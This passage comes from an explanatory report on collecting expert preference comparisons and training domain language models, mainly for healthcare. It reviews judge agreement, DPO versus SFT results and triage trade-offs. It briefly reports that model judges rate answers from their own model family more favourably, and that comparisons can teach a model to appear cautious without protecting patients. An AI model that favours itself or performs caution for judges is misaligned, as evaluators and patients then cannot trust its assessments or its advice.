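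Read strictly, these criteria let a trivial difference in accuracy outweigh a complete failure to ask about the patient's condition. A hospital could add that a safety difference counts only if it might change what the patient does. It could also specify that a reply to a man with chest pain should not be enthusiastic. A pilot will usually expose such gaps. A few judges label the same fifty pairs, discuss the ones they disagree on, and rewrite the instructions.

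### Who should judge?

Domain experts can spot problems that most other people cannot, such as a missing warning sign or an unsuitable investment. But their expertise is narrow, so "doctor" may be too broad a job description. For example, *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test of automatic judges for medical models, reports using three registered general practitioners with four to five years of experience, who trained on a written guideline and then judged six qualities separately.

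Even experts' choices partly reflect how an answer is presented. Elhassan and colleagues analyzed 5,168 comparisons for which the clinicians had also graded both answers. The clinicians rarely chose an answer they had graded as less harmless (4.0 percent) or less accurate (2.1 percent), but the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46 percent of cases and no better on accuracy in 39 percent. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

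The clinicians may still have chosen well. When both answers are perfectly safe, the choice has to rest on something else, and clarity matters to patients. The two groups of features also overlap heavily in what they explain. But about a fifth of the comparisons showed no advantage on any safety-related criterion, so training on them would mainly teach presentation. Asking judges to grade safety as well as choose an answer makes it possible to find these pairs and decide how many to keep.

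Lay users are the best judges of whether they understood a reply, found it condescending or would act on it, but they can't reliably notice what it left out. For example, a saver may like a confident recommendation because he doesn't know which questions an adviser should have asked first.

Crowd workers, paid labellers who need no domain training, can apply explicit rules, such as checking whether a reply asks about debts or whether an advert names a disease. They are less suited to deciding whether it matters that a reply left out a question. When a task is too hard, they may take a shortcut, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers apparently did by treating copied sentences as accurate.

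Building comparisons from observed behaviour avoids the gap between what people say and what they do. For example, a company can build pairs from click data by treating the advert that more people clicked as the chosen one. Clicks show which text drew attention in a particular place and time, but not whether the claim was lawful or the buyer was later satisfied. In finance, the relevant outcome may take years to appear, and market movements can make bad advice look good.

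Model judges are cheap and consistent, and on some tasks they come close to expert judgement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared nine model judges with ten physicians who graded short answers. The best model agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as a single physician agreed with the others. But four of the five models tested on their own answers rated them more favourably than models from other families did. The physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, while seven of the nine models abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that model judges relied more than experts did on surface overlap with a reference answer, and often missed errors that depended on context.

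A model that plays an expert is also a poor guide to how much experts differ. Chandak and colleagues told twelve models to advise as an experienced physician and gave them each dilemma ten times. In 82 percent of cases, including many that divided real physicians, the typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times. Some developers have a model write pairs in the role of several kinds of practitioner, but this does not guarantee the range of opinion found among real practitioners.

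Most sets of comparisons for a domain will need more than one kind of judge. A clinic could ask doctors to compare replies on safety and patients to compare safe replies on clarity, since neither group can do the other's job well.

### Collecting labels and settling disputes

The labelling screen should hide which model wrote each response and randomise the order of the responses. It should also offer options besides choosing one of the two. *MedSonor* (2026), which evaluates a medical model that processes clinical audio, let physicians mark a comparison as a tie or as unjudgeable. They chose "unjudgeable" for 12 of 720 judgements.

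The two options mean different things in training. A developer can count a tie as half a vote for each response. If d is the score gap, the loss is then

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = 0. This is useful for teaching the reward model that a difference should not matter. If a judge marks a long and a short version of the same good advice as tied, the pair pushes the model to stop giving credit for length. A comparison the judge could not assess should not count as a tie, because it says nothing about whether the difference matters.

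Judges may mark a pair as comparable when they can't tell which is better, unless the interface gives them a separate option for that. In the study by Won and colleagues, a gastroenterology specialist marked 22 of 41 pairs as comparable and preferred the same simulator in 18 of the other 19. A specialist in that field told the researchers that respiratory and circulatory cases, which they had not seen for many years, were harder to judge and led to more ties. Many of the ties therefore probably reflected the judge's limited experience rather than equal quality.

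Some pairs should go to every judge, to measure agreement and find people who have misunderstood the instructions. The Polish exam study included 15 control items in each expert's set of 200 and removed one of six annotators as an outlier. The remaining items may need only one or two judges if someone settles disputes. Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to most questions and brought in a tenth physician when there was no majority. Zhang and colleagues had annotators cross-check one another's labels and a medical expert resolve discrepancies.

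The adjudicator has more influence than their number of labels suggests, because they alone decide the contested cases. Recording the reason for each ruling helps identify recurring reasons, which should be added to the instructions.

### A test set that the model has not seen

Before training, the developer should set aside a share of the prompts, with all their variants, for testing. If the saver with debts is in the training set and an almost identical saver is in the test set, a good result may only show that the model has memorized the case. The test set should contain a larger share of rare, dangerous requests than ordinary traffic does, or an average over several hundred easy questions will hide a failure.

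Each test pair should also have more judges than each training pair. If 10 percent of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will appear to be only 90 percent accurate. A model that is right 80 percent of the time will score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent, assuming its errors are unrelated to those in the labels.

### How far do experts agree?

Raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks because guessing produces more of it when there are fewer options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

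κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to larger groups of judges. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale and can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

Much of the published evidence concerns grading or tagging. To check their dilemmas, Chandak and colleagues asked physicians whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards values such as autonomy and justice. Pairs of physicians gave the same tag 59.0 percent of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.527. Most disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all, rather than whether the option promoted or violated it.

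Agreement between experts can depend on what they are asked to judge. The ten physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study had a mean kappa of 0.612 when they graded answers as correct or incorrect, but an alpha of only 0.208 when they rated the difficulty of the questions. They had a reference answer for grading correctness but had to rate difficulty by their own sense of what is hard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, kappa between experts was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user said, though the second figure is uncertain because the experts rated only 60 replies.

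None of these tasks is the same as choosing between two responses. Comparing can be easier than grading when one answer is plainly better, or harder when both are acceptable. A few studies report agreement on actual choices, two of them outside medicine. *TaP* (2025) covers general requests, and *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Nath, Siledar and colleagues, 2024) covers summaries of product reviews.

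| Study | Judges | Choice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MedSonor* | 6 physicians | Two medical models' responses, or a tie | 59.6% |
| Chandak and colleagues | 25 physicians | Two defensible recommendations | Fleiss' kappa 0.244 |
| Won and colleagues | 3 physicians | Two simulated patients' replies, or a tie | Fleiss' kappa near 0 |
| Nath and colleagues | 3 language-technology researchers | Two summaries of the same reviews | Fleiss' kappa 0.63 |
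| *TaP* | General annotators | Two general-purpose answers, or a tie | Nearly 80% |

The *MedSonor* figure is the closest to what a hospital would collect, but it comes from 18 shared comparisons, and its 95 percent interval runs from 46 to 74 percent. Seniority didn't obviously help, since the two attending physicians agreed only 52.9 percent of the time. Chandak and colleagues chose cases on which reasonable doctors might differ, so low agreement is unsurprising. In the study by Won and colleagues, kappa was low partly because the labels were unevenly distributed. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to uneven labels, was still only 0.06 overall, but it rose to 0.48 on cases where the physicians committed to an answer within their area of confidence.

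*Med-RewardBench* reports that at least two of its three experts agreed on every item. If there are only two options, at least two of three judges must always agree, so this result is not strong evidence that the experts' judgments were consistent.

### What agreement says about accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each of two judges independently finds it with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

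a = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 68 percent of the time, then 2p² − 2p + 0.32 = 0, which gives p = 0.8 or p = 0.2. Assuming the judges do better than guessing, each is right 80 percent of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives:

| Two judges agree | Each is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
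|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

Using more judges per pair means fewer pairs for the same money. When judges agree 68 percent of the time, 3,000 judgements can provide either 3,000 single labels, of which about 600 are wrong, or 1,000 majority labels, of which about 104 are wrong. For training, the larger set may well be better, because random errors shrink the gap that the reward model learns but do not reverse it, and the extra prompts cover more situations. For a test set, where each wrong label distorts the result, majority labels are usually worth the extra cost.

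The formula depends on the judges making independent errors. If they all favour longer answers, they will agree more often without being right more often. The *TaP* project found that model labellers agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Under the formula, 90 percent agreement would mean 95 percent accuracy, but models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes.

### When nobody is wrong

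A second assumption is that a right answer exists. One of the dilemmas in Chandak and colleagues' set asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. Suppose that, in a case like this, 80 percent of doctors put the patient's safety first and 20 percent put autonomy first, and that every doctor applies their own priority perfectly. Two doctors picked at random agree with probability

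0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The figure is the same as before, but no one has made an error. A majority of three doctors now favours safety about 90 percent of the time, and a larger panel does so almost always. Adding judges brings the label closer to the truth when disagreement comes from error, but here it only removes the minority's view from the data. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option had more than 70 percent support among the 25 physicians, so a majority label would have hidden a substantial minority.

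Showing judges the same pairs again some weeks later helps tell the two situations apart. Judges who make independent random errors will agree with their own earlier choices only about 68 percent of the time. Judges with stable values will nearly always repeat their choices, even though they disagree with one another. Real data will usually contain a mixture, and a judge can repeat a mistake consistently, so it helps to ask judges for their reasons as well.

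Judges who make errors need better training. When judges disagree about values, someone with the authority to decide, such as a hospital's ethics committee, should settle the question and can write the decision into the criteria. Alternatively, the prompt can state the patient's priorities, or judges can prefer a reply that explains both options and asks about those priorities. Removing outliers is risky in these cases because an outlier may be the only judge who holds a view that many patients share.

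### How a set of 940 pairs was enough

Expert labels are slow to collect. If two clinicians each spend a minute on every item, a set of 15,000, the size Zhang and colleagues used, takes 500 hours of clinician time. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but they had to learn what judges cared about from raw text. Nath and colleagues, at IIT Bombay and the Indian online retailer Flipkart, built much of that information into their reward model in advance.

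Their task was to summarise customer reviews of a product. Experts from an e-commerce platform helped them choose seven properties of a good summary: coverage of the product's features, faithfulness to reviewers' opinions, coverage of those opinions, conciseness, relevance, absence of invented content, and correct language. A language model, Mistral-7B, scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each property. The reward model was a small neural network that saw only these seven numbers:

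r(reviews, summary) = f(v₁, v₂, …, v₇)

The scoring function f was trained on 940 pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Because its input was seven properties instead of hundreds of words, it only had to learn how people trade those properties off against one another. Invented content influenced the score most, which matched the reasons the labellers gave for rejecting summaries. The labellers were language-technology researchers who had worked on opinion summarisation, so they were experts in the task more than in retail.

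The researchers then used the reward model to train a summariser and compared it with several alternatives. ROUGE-L, the measure in the table, is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary. The scores are for a revised set of Amazon summaries, and the lengths are for the original Amazon benchmark.

| Method | Human pairs | ROUGE-L | Average length in words |
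|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | None | 14.69 | – |
| SFT on model-written summaries | None | 18.07 | 81 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic preferences | None | 18.61 | 80 |
| Reinforcement learning on the plain average of the seven scores | None | 18.81 | 91 |
| Reinforcement learning on the learned reward | 940 | 19.23 | 82 |
| DPO | 940 | 15.03 | 139 |

The final system beat the best earlier one by about 4.5 ROUGE points, but SFT on a better dataset accounts for 3.4 of those. Using the seven properties with equal weights adds 0.7, and learning the weights from people adds 0.4. ROUGE is a crude measure, however, and the human evaluation was more favourable. Three further researchers preferred the final system's summaries to those of an earlier leading system 68 percent of the time, on a benchmark of 32 products.

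DPO did badly on the same 940 pairs, perhaps because the preferred summaries were longer. They averaged 85 words, compared with 67 for the others, because labellers liked specific detail. The DPO model then wrote summaries of 139 words. The seven-number reward model did not take length as a direct input, and one of its inputs measured conciseness.

Nath and colleagues say their method needs less than one twenty-first of the usual data, but they compare their set with the smallest public preference dataset. Their experiment shows that 940 pairs can be enough, but it didn't measure how many an ordinary reward model would have needed for the same task. The method also depends on knowing the relevant properties and having a model that can score them. If a bank's list of properties omits whether a reply asks about debts, this reward model can't learn to reward that question, however many pairs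 it is trained on.

### A pair's value depends on the model

A well-made pair can still be useless or even harmful to a particular model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a small training step on each pair would improve a model's performance on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 general-purpose pairs into thirds by this estimate and continued training on each third. The bottom third made the model worse at predicting preferences it had not seen, and the top third made it overfit to a narrow group of pairs. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement.

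The exact calculation took about ten hours for a model with one billion parameters, so the method uses a shortcut that took five minutes. The shortcut computes two quantities for each pair. The first is the gap inside the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the model already favours the chosen response. The second is the difference between the model's loss on the pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation set. The method keeps pairs in the middle range on both.

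Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 64 percent of pairs that this method selected had a win rate of 84 percent against its SFT version, as judged by another model. Training on all the pairs gave a win rate of 78 percent, and training on only the discarded pairs gave 64 percent. The selections for different models overlapped only partly, with more overlap within a model family than between families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores, which don't take into account the model being trained, raised Llama's win rate on one small benchmark from 74 to 80 percent but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62 to 52 percent.

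These experiments used general requests and evaluated the results with model judges, so the right share to keep in a medical or financial set may be quite different. They do suggest that a dataset a bank purchased, or built for last year's model, may not suit its current one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that generating pairs with the SFT model itself was a strong competing method.

Automatic selection needs particular care when the set of expert comparisons is small. The method scores each pair by its effect on the validation data, so if that data contains no emergencies, it may discard the pairs about chest pain as unhelpful. Someone who knows the domain should review the pairs it marks for removal.

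## What do comparisons add to pretraining and to imitation of examples?

A hospital that wants a better model can pay for more medical text to train it on, more example answers for it to imitate, or more human comparisons of answers. The best choice depends partly on whether training after pretraining teaches a model anything new or only brings out what it has already learned, which is disputed.

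### The superficial alignment debate

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a model called LIMA on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples and found that it followed instructions well. They proposed what is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, comparisons can select among the ways a model can already answer a patient, but they can't improve its ability to diagnose.

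Opponents think later training also changes what a model can do. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples but reasoning kept improving with more. In the paper's own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, a little SFT was likewise enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. This reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, though, so the result is only weak evidence about training on preferences.

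*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment by changing only a pretrained model's output layer, which turns its internal state into next-token probabilities. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut a toxicity score from 0.77 to zero but raised accuracy on school mathematics only from about 4 to 14 percent. The fully trained model remained ahead in mathematics and factual accuracy. By this measure, changing only the output layer could stop a bank's model from insulting clients but would not teach it to calculate their loan repayments.

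Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to limit superficial changes to the output layer. They ask instead how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given access to model θ

The program may contain a prompt, compressed examples for fine-tuning or a small set of extra weights, all measured in bits so that they can be compared. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model.

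The programs were often very short. On school mathematics problems, the pretrained models solved at most 30 percent unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to 72 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78 percent, and even the largest programs did not do much better. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, and fine-tuning on examples did better when programs could be longer.

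Post-training made good performance much easier to reach. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. But post-training also raised the best score, from 58 to 83 percent in the smaller SmolLM3, which the strict version of the hypothesis would not predict. Some of this gain may have come from training material for the same tests in the post-training data. The measured program lengths are also upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist.

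Much of the dispute is therefore about what it means for a model to have an ability. Olmo 3 could solve most of these problems after pretraining, in the sense that 545 bytes were enough to bring out the ability. A patient with chest pain won't supply those bytes, so a hospital should care more about what the model does by default, which later training can change a great deal.

### Savage and colleagues' medical experiment

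Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct medical test of SFT against preference training in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each task, they trained several SFT models, chose the best on a development set, and trained it further with DPO. They then compared the original, SFT and DPO models on unseen test items.

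Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's assignments to a category that are correct with the share of the cases in that category that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Llama 3: start | SFT | DPO | Mistral: start | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1–5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
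| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Physician or medical assistant (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgent or non-urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

For clinical reasoning, the models answered 410 medical licensing questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and at least two physicians graded each answer. DPO added 8 points for Llama 3 and 7 for Mistral, and both gains were unlikely to be due to chance. SFT was enough for recognising urinary infections, where an explicit rule required the description to mention both white cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. After training on 300 examples, both models scored close to perfect, so DPO had little to improve.

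The abstract gives Mistral's SFT score for choosing between a physician and a medical assistant as 0.52, while the results section gives 0.58. The lower figure is almost certainly right. An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), also reports how often the models handled each kind of message correctly:

| Messages handled correctly | Llama 3: start | SFT | DPO | Mistral: start | SFT | DPO |
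|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a physician | 30% | 34% | 80% | 20% | 25% | 64% |
| For a medical assistant | 99% | 99% | 84% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Urgent | 89% | 76% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Non-urgent | 70% | 69% | 90% | 85% | 83% | 78% |

SFT barely changed Mistral's choice between physician and assistant. If about 70 percent of the messages were for a physician and the F1 score describes the assistant's messages, these rates give scores of about 0.50 before SFT and 0.52 after. Llama 3's score was 0.58, so the other figure may be a copying error.

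The urgency results are more worrying. Llama 3's F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.91 even though it recognised far fewer urgent messages. One can reproduce all six urgency scores by assuming that F1 describes the non-urgent messages and that about 38 of the 200 test messages (19 percent) were urgent. On those assumptions, Llama 3 missed about 4 urgent messages before training and 14 after DPO, while its false alarms fell from about 49 to 16. Mistral's F1 score fell, but it missed about 9 urgent messages instead of 14, with about 11 more false alarms.

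A clinic that cares most about missed emergencies would therefore conclude that DPO helped Mistral and harmed Llama 3, the opposite of what it would conclude from the F1 scores. This could happen because each training pair contrasted a correct label with an incorrect one, so a missed emergency counted the same as a false alarm.

### What the pairs contained

Savage and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare two responses. They built their pairs from existing answers and labels:

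| Task | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | Answer from the exam key | Randomly selected wrong option |
| Summarising | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary |
| Urinary infections | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Triage | One physician's label | The other label |

The experiment therefore tests learning from contrasts more than learning from human choices between responses. Marking exam answers against a key does not require weighing urgency against completeness, and the physician who labelled the triage messages followed written criteria. The study also excluded ambiguous messages, where clinicians' preferences would probably have mattered most.

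The summarising result is weaker evidence than its small P values suggest. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and also graded the trained models' output, so a model could score higher by writing more like GPT-4 without necessarily becoming more useful to a doctor. The improvement over SFT was also only 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale.

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO's negative examples allow the model to recognise more complex patterns. This is plausible for the exam questions, because a wrong option is often a diagnosis that resembles the right one, and learning to reject it trains the model not to confuse the two.

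The triage results are harder to explain this way. With only two labels, the chosen label already identifies the rejected one, so DPO had no extra information about the messages. SFT on "physician" also makes "medical assistant" less likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. Yet with DPO, the share of physician messages that Llama 3 routed correctly rose from 34 to 80 percent. The difference must lie in how the two methods train the model, but the study doesn't identify which part of DPO was responsible. More SFT probably wouldn't have produced the same gain, since the researchers trained until the validation error levelled off.

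Neither method can teach a model everything it lacks. In the earlier version of the study, the models had to diagnose the cause of low blood sodium from three laboratory values in otherwise identical cases. Both models started with an F1 score of 0.18. After SFT and DPO, Mistral scored 0.16 and Llama 3 scored 0.27, which was not a significant improvement. If the score is an average over the three equally common diagnoses, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would score 0.17. The 700 training examples apparently taught neither model to use the laboratory values. The journal article leaves this task out.

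### When a wider margin doesn't help

*MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller benefit from DPO. The model has 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as Mistral 7B. The researchers pretrained it on 29.5 billion tokens of general text and then on medical text, before applying SFT and DPO separately for each medical test. As with the licensing questions, each DPO pair contained the correct answer and an incorrect one.

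DPO widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers from 0.10 to 0.54, but average accuracy on four tests rose only from 37.0 to 38.4 percent.

Widening the gap between right and wrong answers improves accuracy only if it changes which answer the model ranks highest. Suppose a model's log-probability for the right answer, minus that for its best wrong answer, is +0.6, +0.3 and −0.6 on three questions. The average gap is 0.1, and the model gets two questions right. Multiplying every gap by five gives +3.0, +1.5 and −3.0, which raises the average to 0.5, but the model still gets the same two questions right. It also becomes more confident in its mistake, as the odds in favour of the wrong answer rise from about 1.8 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A clinic that uses a model's confidence to decide which answers a doctor should check would need to recheck how reliable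 that confidence is after DPO.

To answer a new question correctly, a model needs the relevant knowledge, and the training pairs must have taught it to use that knowledge. Rahman and colleagues conclude that their small model lacked the knowledge, so DPO mostly sharpened distinctions it could already make. Llama 3 and Mistral had much more capacity to store medical facts, and DPO may have helped them give the right diagnosis where they had previously given a similar one. That would explain why DPO gained 7 or 8 points with these models and 1.4 with the small one.

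The format of the tests may matter as much as the size of the models. Rahman and colleagues' model only ranked the options it was given, while Savage and colleagues' models had to write an answer. The written answers could also fail by being vague or by addressing a slightly different question, and training could correct those failures without adding medical knowledge. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of the same Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answered 64 percent of multiple-choice licensing questions correctly. Multiple-choice questions are easier, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Llama 3's initial 7 percent understated its knowledge.

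Neither experiment varied model size or format on its own, so these explanations remain untested. One could separate them by training models of several sizes on the same pairs and testing each with and without the options.

### What does each training stage contribute?

The most obvious way to add missing knowledge is continued pretraining, which means training a pretrained model further on next-token prediction with text from the domain. Rahman and colleagues did this with medical passages selected from the web. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 27.3 to 13.6 on held-out medical passages, but accuracy on three medical tests stayed at about 30 percent during this training. The model had learned what medical writing looks like but not many more of the facts needed to answer the test questions.

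A larger model benefited more. Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, describe DiagnosticSLM, a model with 3 billion parameters that Hitachi researchers built to diagnose faults in cars. They continued pretraining Llama 3.2 on 206 million tokens of automotive text, then used SFT on a mixture of 20,000 automotive and 52,000 general examples, and finally DPO. They tested several combinations on 876 multiple-choice questions:

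| Training added to the pretrained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| General SFT | 30.7% |
| Automotive text, then general SFT | 37.8% |
| Mixed SFT | 38.2% |
| Automotive text, then mixed SFT | 44.4% |
| Automotive text, mixed SFT, then DPO | 45.3% |

Training on automotive text added about 7 points when it was followed by general SFT and about 6 when it was followed by mixed SFT. Including automotive examples in SFT also added about 7 points. Kumar and colleagues describe the two as working synergistically, but the combined gain was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two seem to have contributed largely independently.

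The benefit of the automotive text appeared only after SFT had taught the model to answer. Immediately after continued pretraining, the model chose option C for 868 of the 876 questions and scored 23.5 percent, worse than before and slightly below chance. This is what one would expect if continued pretraining supplies knowledge and SFT makes it usable. Testing a model straight after continued pretraining can therefore hide the benefit of the text.

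DPO added 0.9 points, or eight questions, which could easily be chance. It took 144 hours of processor time, more than continued pretraining (118) or SFT (47), although preparing the automotive text had taken about 5,400 hours. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, so the result doesn't show what automotive preferences would add. Kumar and colleagues plan to collect automotive pairs. General preferences about how to answer are unlikely to teach a model why a brake squeals. A multiple-choice test would also miss most of what pairs from mechanics might teach, such as telling a driver to stop before explaining the likely fault.

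### The Aloe healthcare models: training and prompting

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues skipped continued pretraining because of its cost. They started with pretrained models of four sizes, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used about 2 million examples for SFT. Most were medical, and about a fifth were general, to keep the models from losing their other abilities. They then merged each model's weights with those of its maker's instruction-trained version.

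The team applied DPO last, in two stages. The first used roughly 250,000 pairs, of which about 103,000 were medical answers that GPT-4 had ranked and the rest were general and safety preferences. The second used only attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. The team wanted DPO to shape style, tone and safety, and reports that the finished models resisted kinds of attack that were not used in training.

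On multiple-choice medical tests, the gains over the makers' own versions were modest, while better prompting added more:

| Model | Maker's version | Aloe | Aloe with elaborate prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 67.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.0% | 70.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.3% | 82.5% | 85.7% |

The Aloe column combines the effects of SFT, merging and DPO, so it can't show what the preference pairs contributed. It may also overstate how much medicine the Qwen models learned. The pretrained Qwen 7B model scored 68.7 percent, higher than the 67.0 percent of Alibaba's instruction-trained version. If the tests were comparable, about half of Aloe's 3.4-point gain recovered accuracy the model had lost in Alibaba's training.

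The elaborate prompting added five similar questions with worked answers to the prompt, drawn from a collection of about 192,000. The model then answered each question twenty times, with the options in different orders, and a vote decided the final answer. With this method, the 8-billion-parameter Aloe model matched the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had scored 77.4 percent. Each answer takes about twenty times the usual computation, on a longer prompt. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the worked examples from that of the repeated attempts, and voting is harder when the answer is a letter to a patient instead of one of four options.

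### Choosing a method for a domain behaviour

The experiments with 3-billion and 0.1-billion-parameter models suggest that continued pretraining is most useful when a model lacks domain knowledge and has the capacity to store it. A car manufacturer might use it to teach a model the vocabulary of its repair manuals. But continued pretraining, like pretraining itself, is a poor way to set behaviour. A model trained on more financial journalism will know more about funds, but it may also become more inclined to recommend a fund before asking about the user's debts.

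SFT can teach a model behaviour it hardly ever shows, such as following a bank's procedure when a client reports a bereavement, whereas preference training usually leaves very rare replies rare. SFT also handles explicit rules well, as the urinary infection task showed. It is weaker at fine distinctions because it doesn't train on rejected answers. But DPO does not always improve on SFT. Clinicians in infertility care have preferred a model trained with SFT.

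Comparisons work best for teaching a model to choose among replies it can already produce. For example, a model that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance in 20 percent of its replies needs no new medical facts to do so in 95 percent. But comparisons cannot reliably teach a model facts it doesn't know. If it doesn't know that two drugs interact, it may learn to sound cautious about every combination, which could satisfy judges without protecting the patient.

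Prompting is the natural way to supply facts that change or that belong to one person, such as today's interest rate or a patient's list of medicines. It can also bring out abilities the model already has, often with very little text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that fine-tuning overtook prompting as the amount of added information grew, so a bank with thousands of examples of good advice will probably do better to train the model on them than to put them in a prompt.

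Before paying for comparisons, a developer can find out why the model is failing. The developer first samples twenty or thirty replies to each of a few dozen difficult requests and has an expert look for good ones. If good replies appear some of the time, comparisons can make them more common. If they appear only after the developer adds the relevant facts to the prompt, the model lacks knowledge, and the developer should keep supplying those facts or train on domain text. If the facts make no difference but a worked example does, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the better choice.

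## What has preference training achieved in healthcare?

Besides getting its facts right, a model that gives medical advice should, at a minimum, send people to urgent care when they need it, ask for missing facts, admit uncertainty, comfort people who are afraid, and use plain language. Judges can reward each of these behaviours when they compare answers, but the behaviours often conflict.

Suppose a woman of 34 tells a hospital's chatbot that she has had a terrible headache since the morning and fears a brain tumour. The chatbot could comfort her by saying, truthfully, that most headaches are harmless, but she might then stay at home with a bleed in the brain. Asking whether the pain came on within seconds would help to distinguish a bleed from a harmless headache, but if the pain did start that suddenly, the question would have delayed the advice to go to hospital. If the chatbot explained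 everything that nobody can tell from a message, she might miss that advice altogether.

Escalation involves a trade-off of its own. Let p be the chance that she has an emergency, and suppose that missing one does C times as much harm as an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending her is the better choice when

p × C > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + C)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, the model should send a patient to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 2 percent. Judges who prefer whichever reply is more likely to be right would set that threshold at 50 percent. Savage and colleagues' triage pairs had this weakness because they gave missed emergencies and false alarms equal weight. A hospital should therefore tell judges roughly how many wasted trips it would accept to avoid one missed emergency.

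### Infertility care: matching the record or convincing the clinician

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of adapting a model to plan infertility treatment, using 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. Each record included the patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and medical history. The model had to explain its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, the treatment, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose.

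The researchers first applied SFT to OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3. The hospital's doctors had not written out their reasoning for thousands of patients, so a language model wrote it, following six sample cases that two physicians had edited. The researchers then tried three additions to the SFT model:

- For DPO, the chosen answer came from the hospital's record and the rejected one from the SFT model.
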